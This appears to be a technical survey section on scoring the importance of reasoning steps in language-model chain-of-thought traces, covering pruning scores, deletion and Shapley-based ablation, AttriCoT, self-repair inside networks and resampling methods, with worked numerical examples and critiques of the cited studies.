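Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning the Unsurprising*, reject perplexity because they think it mainly reflects how fluent a text is. They instead use the surprisal of a step's first token, which often shows whether the step continues the previous thought or begins a new one. In their method, ASAP, a language model first writes a short solution from the question and answer and uses it to cut digressions from the original trace. ASAP then removes the steps with the least surprising first tokens until at most 4,096 tokens remain.

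Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming traces pruned in this way. On 268 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks, it solved 36.2%, compared with 33.6% after training on traces pruned by SPIRIT, and wrote 23.5% fewer tokens. These results include the effect of the first stage as well as that of the surprisal score. The researchers also ran each stage separately, which allows a fairer comparison.

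| Test | Unpruned | SPIRIT | First-token surprisal alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 78.0% | 83.5% | 82.3% | 84.1% |
| HumanEval+ | 75.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, older problems | 52.1% | 50.8% | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, recent problems | 31.0% | 33.6% | 35.1% | 36.2% |
| LeetCode | 25.0% | 25.0% | 24.1% | 27.6% |

Surprisal alone beats SPIRIT on three tests and loses on two. The comparison doesn't include random removal of steps, and it uses a simplified version of SPIRIT that computes each step's perplexity only once to save time.

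Some of the gain over unpruned traces may come from a limit on response length. On LeetCode, responses were limited to 10,000 tokens, and the model trained on unpruned traces averaged 8,485, so it probably often reached the limit. With a limit of 12,000, it solved 28.1% of the problems, slightly more than the 27.6% solved by the model trained on pruned traces. In a second model family, ASAP lowered accuracy on the older LiveCodeBench problems from 52.6% to 48.9%.

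Step entropy extends the same idea to whole steps. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, add up the entropies of a step's tokens:

H(Sᵢ) = Σⱼ H(tᵢⱼ)

In one experiment, DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 50 mathematics problems with some of the reasoning steps replaced by a placeholder marking the omission. When the lowest-entropy steps were masked first, accuracy stayed at its original 74% until more than 80% of the steps were masked. Masking the highest-entropy steps first lowered accuracy immediately, and past 40% of steps the model did worse than with no reasoning. Random masking fell between the two and began to lower accuracy at 40%.

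This is weaker evidence that low-entropy steps are redundant than it appears, because the steps differ in length. The 80% of steps with the lowest entropy contained about 40% of the tokens. The other 20% contained the remaining 60%, so they were about six times as long on average. Masking a random 40% of the steps also removes about 40% of the tokens, so both strategies began to reduce accuracy after removing roughly the same amount of text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length biases the summed entropy and propose dividing it by the number of tokens.

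*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares selections of reasoning sentences with equal token counts, using six models from three families on problems in mathematics, logic and science. The experiment ranked sentences by average entropy, kept between 1% and 90% of the reasoning, and made the model answer immediately. Neither high-entropy nor low-entropy sentences were reliably better than random ones. On AIME 2025 and a set of logic puzzles, keeping high-entropy sentences, as the step entropy method does, did worse than random selection for all six models, although some differences were tiny.

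The experiment is better evidence on whether entropy identifies useful steps, because it covers many more models and controls for the amount of text. It isn't an exact repeat, since it used sentences instead of paragraphs and left no placeholder where it removed text.

### How the scores can disagree

The version of SPIRIT for training data averages surprisal over the remaining text. Deleting a step changes this average by removing the step's own tokens and by making later tokens harder or easier to predict. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens with a total surprisal of 20, using natural logarithms. Its perplexity is exp(20/100), or 1.22. Suppose also that the trace contains two 10-token steps, one routine and one surprising, and that deleting either would raise the surprisal of the later text by 3.

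| | Routine step | Surprising step |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the step itself | 0.5 | 10 |
| Increase in later surprisal if deleted | 3 | 3 |
| Average surprisal of the remaining text | (20 − 0.5 + 3)/90 = 0.25 | (20 − 10 + 3)/90 = 0.14 |
| Perplexity of the remaining text | 1.28 | 1.16 |

The later text depends equally on both steps, but SPIRIT would delete the surprising one, while a method that prunes predictable steps would delete the routine one. PIR could favor either, because its score depends only on the answer. If both steps were calculations, neither would be eligible for deletion under PIR.

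Both policies beat random removal in the papers that proposed them. This is easier to explain if traces contain so much spare text that removing quite different parts does little harm than if each policy measured the importance of individual steps. Entropy-based methods conflict in the same way. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* points out that some prune low-entropy text and others keep it.

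### Predictable steps that the answer needs

Cui and colleagues give an example of a predictable step that matters. A class has 40 students, a tenth are absent, and three quarters of those present are in the classroom. The solution states that 4 students are absent, then that 40 − 4 = 36 are present, and then that 36 × 3/4 = 27 are in the classroom. The subtraction is almost certain to follow "4 students are absent", but if it is deleted, the 36 in the next line is unexplained. Cui and colleagues therefore merge the two lines into (40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27, which keeps the subtraction and removes only the sentence around it.

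Digits show the same thing at the token level. When the context calls for a number, the model has few candidates, so entropy tends to be low, but numbers carry much of the content in mathematics. In the comparison of equal-length selections, keeping the low-entropy tokens of a mathematics trace worked better than keeping random tokens for most lengths. When the low-entropy selection left out numbers, it did worse than the random selection on one benchmark.

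Li and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that low-entropy steps matter little. They prove that

I(Sⱼ; A | all other steps) ≤ H(Sⱼ | earlier steps)

The left side is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the step reduces uncertainty about the answer A for someone who already knows all the other steps. The inequality holds because a step can't provide more information about the answer than there is uncertainty about the step, and knowing the later steps can't increase that uncertainty on average.

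However, the inequality is about association, not the effect of changing the step. If the model always writes "36 are present" at a certain point, the step has zero entropy, so its mutual information with the answer is also zero. The next line may still use the 36, and replacing it with 35 may change the answer. Deleting or corrupting the step creates a case that never occurs in the distribution the inequality describes.

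The bound also works in only one direction, since a step with high entropy may have no relation to the answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that some high-entropy tokens are just connectives, and combines entropy with a score for the effect of altering a token.

The first words of a reasoning step may reveal little about its effect on the answer. Two self-checks from Du and colleagues both begin with "Alternatively, maybe", but one left the probability of the model's final answer unchanged, while the other found a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. First-token surprisal could distinguish them only by how likely the model was to change direction at each point.

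Low surprisal is some evidence that a step is unimportant in the sense that the model could replace it, but later steps may still use it. If someone deletes a predictable step and lets the model continue writing, the model will probably write something equivalent, so the answer may not change. If the model must answer immediately, it has to do the missing calculation without writing it down.

### Fluency, length and position

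Perplexity also depends on how a text is written. Among the examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and one with very simple vocabulary and structure had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. Perplexity can therefore make a reasoning step look redundant because it is plainly worded, or informative because it contains an unusual phrase.

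A step's perplexity also depends on its author. *RealMath-Eval* found that model-written steps had lower perplexity than human-written ones under all three scoring models, and rewriting the human steps in another style did not close the gap. This is a problem when scoring human solutions, or when scoring one model's traces with another model. PIR partly avoids it by comparing the same answer tokens with and without a step, so the style of the answer largely cancels out.

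The choice of scoring model can also change which steps look important. Cui and colleagues got better results when they pruned training data for two older models using perplexities from LLaMA3-8B instead of the models' own. They suggest that a weaker model's perplexity reflects how natural the language is and how well the model understands mathematical notation, as well as the importance of the steps.

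Summing over tokens makes long steps look important, as it does with attention weights. Averaging avoids this, but a single unlikely token then affects the score of a short text more than that of a long one. Cui and colleagues leave the first token out of their perplexity calculation because its probability is often very low, which would make perplexity depend on length. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) identifies punctuation as another influence on perplexity.

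Position also affects these scores. The last words of a sentence are often easier to guess than the first, because fewer continuations remain open. Late steps can repeat names, formulas and results from earlier ones, which makes them more predictable whether or not the answer depends on them. Nikankin and colleagues found that the importance signal in their models' activations had little correlation with a step's length or position. If that holds generally, a score that mostly tracks length or position is a poor measure of importance.

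### What successful pruning shows

These scores have advantages for shortening traces. Surprisal and entropy need no further sampling. PIR needs an extra calculation for every step it tests, but this takes far less compute than generating many new continuations. Pruning by step entropy left DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark at 88.2% with 30% fewer reasoning tokens. Its accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 problems fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems.

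If accuracy holds steady after pruning, the model could do without the removed steps as a group, on those problems and with that way of producing an answer. This is weak evidence about which steps matter if the model didn't need the trace. QwQ-32B solved 94.1% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems with its full reasoning, 93.6% after pruning by step entropy and 93.9% with no reasoning. On AIME 2024, the figures were 79.1%, 74.1% and 62.1%, so the remaining steps did help there.

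Successful pruning also doesn't show that the score was responsible. Nikankin and colleagues removed steps in random order, undoing any removal after which the model no longer answered reliably or the remaining text became too improbable. For GPT-OSS-20B on one set of mathematics problems, this left 26.2% of the steps in the part of the trace they searched. Ordering the removals by each step's influence inside the model left 23.0%, so most of the reduction came from testing each removal, not from the ranking. Comparing scores can still be useful. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* that pruning by an intervention-based score generally preserves accuracy better than pruning by step entropy.

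Successful pruning also does not show the effect of each removed step. Suppose a trace contains a wrong sum and a sentence that corrects it. Removing both may leave the answer unchanged because their large effects cancel, but removing only the correction would make the answer wrong. Likewise, if two sentences state the same intermediate result, keeping one and removing the other does not show that the kept sentence is more important.

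Tests that train a new model on pruned traces measure a step's effect even less directly. The accuracy figures for PIR and ASAP measure how well a model answers new questions after training on shortened examples. They don't show how much a step mattered to the original solution, because a check that corrected that solution may be poor training material, and a step the original model never used may be worth teaching.

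## Deleting steps and measuring what is lost

The pruning methods in the previous section delete steps to shorten a trace. Researchers also delete steps to measure how much they matter. They remove part of a trace, have the model answer from what is left, and check how the answer changes. Such an experiment measures different things depending on which text remains and whether the model can write new steps before it answers.

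### Four designs

Most experiments on a trace with steps s₁ to sₙ use one of four designs. Three of them usually end with a forced answer, meaning the researcher stops the reasoning and immediately prompts for the result.

| Design | What the model reads | What it writes | What the change in the answer measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | every step except sᵢ | a forced answer | effect of sᵢ with the later steps held fixed |
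| Truncation | s₁ to sₖ | a forced answer | joint effect of all steps after sₖ |
| Inserted mistake | s₁ to sᵢ₋₁ and a wrong version of sᵢ | new later steps, then the answer | total effect of that mistake |
| Joint deletion | a chosen set of steps | a forced answer | joint effect of the steps left out |

Researchers can also use truncation to score a single step by comparing the answers when the reasoning is cut just before and just after it. This measures what the step adds to the earlier steps when no later steps follow. Leave-one-out keeps the later steps, so a step can score high under truncation and zero under leave-one-out.

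### The tests of 2023

Several later tests build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They tested whether a 175-billion-parameter assistant model's answers depended on its written reasoning or were already determined beforehand. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 sampled traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

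In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, and also before the first one, and counted how often the forced answer matched the answer after the full trace. In the mistake test, another model wrote a wrong version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there. They summarized each test by the area over the curve, which is 0 if the answer never changes and grows as changes become more frequent. These are the results for four of the eight tasks:

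| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. Accuracy is a poor measure for such a test. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

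Two further tests checked whether something other than the content of the reasoning helps the model. Replacing the trace with a string of dots, which gives the model as many tokens to compute over but no information, did not raise accuracy on any task. Rewording the trace hardly changed accuracy, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on information hidden in the phrasing. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of a trace and let the model write the rest, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and rewording the whole trace would have revealed it to the model.

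On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the problem easier. Lanham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. The same pattern would also appear if larger models could more often answer without the reasoning, and reasoning that a model doesn't need may still correctly describe how it would reach the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning process.

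Later work keeps these designs but changes the details. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single group of three dots, because non-repeating filler was more reliable in earlier experiments. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how the probability of the model's answer changes when the trace is missing or reworded, instead of checking whether the answer itself changes.

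### Whether deletion is correlational

Deleting a step is an intervention, so ablation accuracy doesn't belong among the correlation-based metrics where Yu and colleagues list it. The causal alternative they propose also deletes a step's content, along with everything that follows from it, and then has a model write a new continuation. It differs from leave-one-out only in what happens after the deletion.

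Averaging deletion effects by type of step can reintroduce correlation. If checks of earlier work have small effects, that may be because they come late, when the answer has already been written. But the main problem with ablation accuracy is that it often measures a different effect from the one its users want to measure, and it can go wrong in several ways.

### Two steps that state the same value

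Suppose two steps of a trace each state a value needed for the answer. The model is right 100% of the time if at least one of these steps is present, and 20% of the time if neither is. Deleting one step leaves accuracy at 100%, so leave-one-out gives each step a score of zero, even though deleting both lowers accuracy by 80 percentage points.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides such a joint effect. It averages what a member adds to a group over all the orders in which the members could have joined. Writing v for accuracy with a given set of steps, the value of the first step is

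φ₁ = ½ [v(step 1) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(step 2)] = ½ (100 − 20) + ½ (100 − 100) = 40

The second step also gets 40, and the two shares add up to the 80 points. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same comparison for parts of a network. If two parts play an identical role and only one is needed, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while the Shapley value gives them equal positive scores.

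But a Shapley value of 40 doesn't reveal that the steps duplicate each other. Three different situations produce it:

| | Either step is enough | Each step adds separately | Both steps are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy with one | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Accuracy with both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Shapley value of each | 40 | 40 | 40 |

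*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) raises this as an objection to Shapley values, using the example of two identical models that each receive half the credit although either could be dropped. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit, but neither score on its own shows someone pruning the trace that either step can be deleted but not both. Computing both scores helps, because the gap between them shows how the steps interact.

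Exact Shapley values also take far too much computation for long traces, since they require accuracy for every subset of steps. Ten steps have 1,024 subsets, and 144 steps, the average in the traces of Bogdan and colleagues, have about 2 × 10⁴³. *SalaMAnder* (2025) therefore samples subsets and treats whole mathematical expressions as the units, which reduces the number of units. When Gao (2023) applied Shapley values in *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, a reader objected that they let a group form in any order, whereas order matters in a text. Keeping the retained steps in their original order partly answers this objection, but many subsets will still be incoherent, such as a conclusion with none of the steps that led to it.

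Joint deletion handles duplicates with less computation. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) uses a search that starts with the full trace and repeatedly deletes the step whose removal is estimated to do the least harm, as long as the answer stays the same. In the example above, the search would delete one of the two steps and keep the other. It takes at most about n² tests for n steps. It guarantees only that no single remaining step can be deleted without changing the answer, so a smaller sufficient set may exist. Nikankin and colleagues also search for small sufficient sets, but they check the remaining text more strictly.

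Across six benchmarks, Chowdhury and Manocha could remove 46% of steps on average, and the shortened traces kept the original answer in 86% of cases. Their search rejects any deletion that changes the answer, so a rate below 100% is surprising, though random variation between runs could explain it. They also report that the three most necessary steps account for 65% of all measured necessity. In traces of about ten steps, three steps would account for about 30% if necessity were spread evenly. The 65% figure comes from leave-one-out scores, so steps that back each other up contribute almost nothing to it. Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge this limitation in general terms and interpret the scores only as a step's unique support.

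Redundancy also complicates claims that a model's reasoning is "decorative". *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) treats a change of answer after removing a step as a necessary condition for faithful reasoning. But it concedes that a model that does reason, by several routes, would look decorative, which would mean the condition isn't necessary. The paper argues that this defence fails for the models it classifies as decorative. Removing single steps can't show whether reasoning is redundant or decorative, because the answer stays the same in both cases.

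### Information that survives in later steps

Later lines may still contain a deleted step's result or something computed from it. Leave-one-out keeps those lines, so it measures only the step's direct effect.

Having the model rewrite the later steps, as the mistake test does, avoids this. In all eight tasks that Lanham and colleagues tested, the area over the curve was larger for inserted mistakes than for truncation. A mistake gives the model false information to build on, whereas the model can still work out the right value when a step is missing. Some of the changed answers may also be due to chance, because the model can reach a different answer even when it continues from the original sentence. To separate chance from the effect of the edit, a researcher also has to sample continuations from the original sentence.

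### Gaps that the model fills

The model may also compute what the deleted step contained. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) truncated 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models to find the shortest beginning of each trace after which the forced answer was correct. They called the remaining share of the steps redundant. On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for a correct answer in at least half the traces.

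First steps are unlikely to contain whole solutions. The shortest beginning that Zhai and colleagues consider is one step, so if the model can solve a problem with no written reasoning, the first step looks sufficient. When they gave the beginnings of Qwen3-30B's traces on MATH-500 to GPT-4o mini instead, redundancy fell from 91% to 31%. They suggest that Qwen3 is good at extracting answers from text in its own style, but it may just be better than GPT-4o mini at solving the problems from scratch. Running each model with no trace would help to distinguish these explanations.

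Using the first success also biases redundancy estimates upward. Suppose a model had a 10% chance of guessing correctly at each cut, independently. In a trace of 46 steps, it would guess correctly at least once in the first seven cuts more than half the time, and the trace would then count as at least 85% redundant. Guessing can't explain the many successes at the first cut, but it could inflate the figures for harder problems. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, redundancy was still between 46% and 85%, and the models needed 16 to 32 steps on average before their first correct forced answer.

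If the model is allowed to keep writing after a step is deleted, it can restore the missing step. Resampling methods, covered in the next section, track whether the content of a removed step reappears.

### The same problem inside the network

Researchers who ablate parts of a network instead of parts of a text have found something similar. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 1,209 prompts to study how a 7-billion-parameter model recalls facts. They measured a layer's direct effect as what it adds directly to the logit of the model's top-ranked next token, where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the change affect all later layers.

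For most layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt later layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late layers that normally push down the preferred token also pushed less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads when it loses one.

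Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of the expected drop in the correct token's logit that doesn't occur. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the expected drop, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

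Part of this self-repair occurs because the model rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing the logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything else in it. Rushing and Nanda estimate, with reservations, that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from later components that partly cancel earlier ones. Suppose one component adds x to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract 0.7x. The net contribution is 0.3x. If a researcher removes the first component, the second no longer subtracts anything, and the logit falls by only 0.3x.

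Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains much of what looks like repair. They had four models judge statements true or false, and paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons by degrees. If m is the average of a neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is the activation on the partner minus that on the original, setting the neuron to v gives the dose

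λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, so the midpoint m is 5 and the difference Δ is −2. On the true statement, setting the neuron to 5 is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero, a common way to "remove" a neuron, is a dose of −5, which goes far beyond removing the signal and pushes the model strongly towards the opposite verdict.

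Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict at different doses. Between −1 and 1, the contribution E was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81. It was negative for 52, which means they already worked against the main neurons in the intact model and did so less as the signal weakened, so nothing had to switch on after the ablation. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated for their setting.

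This is good evidence about those components, but it comes from a single task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and they did not test the model in which McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect. Some self-repair may therefore have other causes.

These experiments show that ablating a part can have a much smaller effect than the part's contribution, even when no backup takes over. They also show that "removing" something always means replacing it with something else. None of them deleted reasoning steps. When a step is deleted from a trace, the replacement is a gap, which the model also has to process.

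### Text the model would not have written

Deleting a step can leave text that makes little sense. If one sentence derives y = 3 and the next begins "Substituting this into the first equation", deleting the derivation leaves "this" with nothing to refer to. The model's answer may then change because the value is missing or because the remaining text is incoherent. Only a change caused by the missing value shows that the step was informative, so deletion can overstate a step's importance as well as understate it.

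Filler text and forced answers share the weakness of testing the model under unusual conditions. Lanham and colleagues found that long strings of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks, and they suggest this happened because the model had rarely seen such text in training. Zhai and colleagues end the reasoning after a single step in models that normally write dozens. Rushing and Nanda similarly warn that ablations inside a network can produce combinations of activations that no input would cause. Resampling methods reduce the problem by replacing a step with another that the model might have written at that point.

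### Right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose deleting a step lowers the probability of the correct answer from 99% to 60%. If the researcher records only the most probable answer, that answer stays the same and the step scores zero. Deleting another step, on a problem where the model is unsure, may lower the probability from 51% to 49% and count as a complete loss of accuracy. Averaging over many problems doesn't correct the scores of individual steps.

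Lanham and colleagues give an example in which the scoring nearly missed an effect. In the question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct choice is 7.2% of the population. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model then computed 6%, which was not among the choices. It picked 4.67%, so the test registered a change. If it had picked 7.2%, which is slightly closer to 6%, it would have given its original answer, and the test would have counted the reasoning as unused even though the error had carried through every later step.

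Using probabilities avoids much of this. Chowdhury and Manocha distinguish a set of steps that preserves the answer from one that preserves the whole distribution over answers, which is a stricter requirement. They score a step's necessity by how much a loss, such as the negative log probability of the original answer, increases when that step is missing. The change in perplexity after a deletion, discussed in the previous section, also captures partial effects.

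Choosing only correct traces can also exaggerate the effect of deleting a step when the answers are sampled. If a model gives the right answer 95% of the time after a certain trace, sampling again will produce a wrong answer 5% of the time even if nothing is deleted. The proper baseline is a second answer sampled after the full trace, because the first was selected for being right.

### AttriCoT

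The method of Wei and colleagues, AttriCoT, combines leave-one-out with log probabilities to score the influence of every unit on every later one. The units are pieces of the question, x₁ to x_S, and pieces of the output, y₁ to y_T. For each output unit, Wei and colleagues take ℓₜ, the average log probability of its tokens, and model it as a sum:

ℓₜ = γₜ + Σₛ αₛₜ I(xₛ) + Σᵢ βᵢₜ I(yᵢ) + uₜ

The second sum runs over the output units before t. I(xₛ) and I(yᵢ) are 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is missing. γₜ is a constant, and uₜ is an error term. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores.

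To estimate the coefficients, Wei and colleagues remove each unit in turn, run the model once over the remaining text without generating anything new, and record the log probabilities of all the units after the gap. A question of 5 units and an output of 100 require 105 such runs, plus one with nothing removed, and yield 5,450 scores. Linear regression then fits the coefficients to these scores, with an optional penalty that favors small values.

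In the basic version, the regression has as many distinct cases as coefficients to estimate, so without the penalty it fits perfectly, and each score equals the drop in log probability when one unit is missing. If a sentence has an average log probability of −0.10 in the full trace and −0.85 without an earlier step, that step's score is 0.75. The structural model gives this score a causal interpretation but doesn't change its value.

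AttriCoT therefore has the same problem with redundancy. If two steps state the value that a later step uses, removing either one may barely change the later step's probability, so both get low scores. An extended version, AttriCoT-2x, also removes random pairs of units. If it removed both steps together, the regression would give each a positive score. But it samples only as many pairs as there are units, so with 105 units it tests about 2% of all pairs. Wei and colleagues list the simple interventions and the linear equations as limitations.

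Across units, they found that average influence on later text was roughly constant through the middle of a trace and differed between models mainly at the start and end. The question's share of influence was high at first, fell, and rose again in the middle or later part. They suggest, but haven't yet tested, that the models return to the question to check an answer they have reached.

### Perturbation curves and their circularity

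Wei and colleagues compare methods with perturbation curves. For each output unit, a method ranks all the earlier units by importance. The researchers remove the top-ranked unit, then the top two, and so on up to 20% of the earlier units, and plot how far the log probability of the output unit falls. A larger area under the curve means that the method put more influential units first. These are the areas on GSM8K for traces from four models:

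| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| AttriCoT-2x | 232 | 219 | 140 | 168 |
| Sentence masking | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Ranking by GPT-OSS-120B, with an example | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention-based variant | 107 | 87 | 66 | 58 |

Bogdan and colleagues use sentence masking to estimate direct effects between sentences. They measure how much masking a sentence changes the model's whole distribution over next tokens, using KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. AttriCoT is based only on the tokens that the model actually wrote. It beat masking in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset that Wei and colleagues tested. The exception was Qwen3-8B on a set of logic puzzles, where the two methods performed about equally well.

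The result for the attention-based variant is weak evidence about how well attention weights measure importance, because the variant doesn't rank units by their weights. It sets the weights on a unit's tokens to zero in a single block of the network (an attention layer and the layer that follows it), scales up the remaining weights so that they add up to 1, and passes the result through a shortened network to estimate the new log probabilities. This ignores the unit's influence through other blocks, including information that has already moved to later tokens. The low scores show that the variant is a poor approximation to removing the unit from the text. Testing raw attention weights would require ranking the units by those weights and computing the same curve.

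The evaluation also favors AttriCoT. AttriCoT's basic score is the drop in a unit's log probability after a single removal, and the first point on the curve is that same drop for the top-ranked unit, so without the penalty no other method can do better at that point. Later points are a fairer test because they remove several units together, and a ranking based on single removals can miss units that can substitute for each other. But they still use AttriCoT's outcome measure and its kind of intervention. Sentence masking ranks units by a different outcome, which may explain part of its deficit.

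*SkillShapley* (2026), which scores the steps of skills used by AI agents, relies on the same kind of evidence. Removing the blocks with the highest Shapley values lowered performance faster than removing those ranked highest by simpler methods, including leave-one-out. This supports using the ranking to judge which blocks can't be deleted, but it doesn't show that deletion is the right way to measure importance. Deleting a block may lower performance by making the remaining text confusing, and that drop would also count in the method's favor. A more independent test would rank steps by deletion, then replace steps with other plausible ones and let the model continue. It would check whether replacing the top-ranked steps changes the answer more than replacing the rest.

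## Resampling the reasoning from a chosen step

Resampling avoids the gap that deletion leaves in a trace. The researcher cuts the trace just before a step, lets the model write something else there and continue to an answer, and repeats this many times. A second batch of rollouts keeps the original step and starts just after it. Because the model rewrites everything that follows, any difference between the answers in the two batches reflects the step's total effect.

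### How to score the difference

Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 rollouts from each position in a trace. Rollouts that start after sentence Sᵢ show what happens with it. In rollouts that start before it, the model writes its own sentence Tᵢ at that point. If A is the final answer with Sᵢ and A′ the answer without it, resampling importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

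D_KL[p(A′) ‖ p(A)] = Σₐ p(A′ = a) log [p(A′ = a) / p(A = a)]

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. But Tᵢ often means the same as Sᵢ, and such rollouts reveal little about what would happen without Sᵢ. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the rollouts in which Tᵢ has a different meaning:

D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

Bogdan and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector, and count two sentences as different in meaning if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8.

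Du and colleagues instead use the advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The state s is the question with all the earlier steps, and a is the step being measured. V(s) is the probability of a chosen outcome, such as the correct answer, when the model continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability after the model has also written a. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), shows whether the step made the outcome more or less likely. KL divergence doesn't show this, and it can also rise when probability moves between answers other than the chosen outcome.

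V(s) includes the cases in which the model would have written a anyway. Du and colleagues prove that leaving those cases out gives A(s, a) / (1 − π), where π is the probability that the model writes a at that point. For example, suppose the model is right 90% of the time after a certain step and 40% of the time after a step with a different meaning, and that it writes the original step, or an equivalent one, in 80% of rollouts. If the step is not fixed, the model is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of cases.

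| Score | Compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling importance | 80% with 90% | 0.04 |
| Counterfactual importance | 40% with 90% | 0.75 |
| Advantage | 90% − 80% | 0.10 |
| Advantage against other steps only | 90% − 40% | 0.50 |

The low scores correctly reflect how little the model gained by writing this step when it did, since it would probably have written something equivalent anyway, while the high scores correctly reflect that the step's content mattered. Bogdan and colleagues write that resampling importance may overestimate steps that the model keeps reproducing. In this example it underestimates such a step, and apart from sampling noise it will do so whenever equivalent sentences lead to the same answers.

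Rollouts can also show how a sentence affects later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a given later sentence, or one similar to it, appears after Sᵢ and after a Tᵢ that differs from Sᵢ. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4's in the units place made the sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely. This comparison attributes one unit of a trace to another, which Wei and colleagues say resampling does not do, but it measures total effects and depends on matching sentences by similarity.

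### Why forced answers favor calculations

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with forced answers on their 20 traces. They had chosen ten competition problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They collected 100 forced answers after every sentence and scored the sentence by the KL divergence between the answer distributions just before and just after it. They left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

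Calculations had the largest effects with forced answers, but plans and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking, had the highest average counterfactual importance. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama showed a similar pattern.

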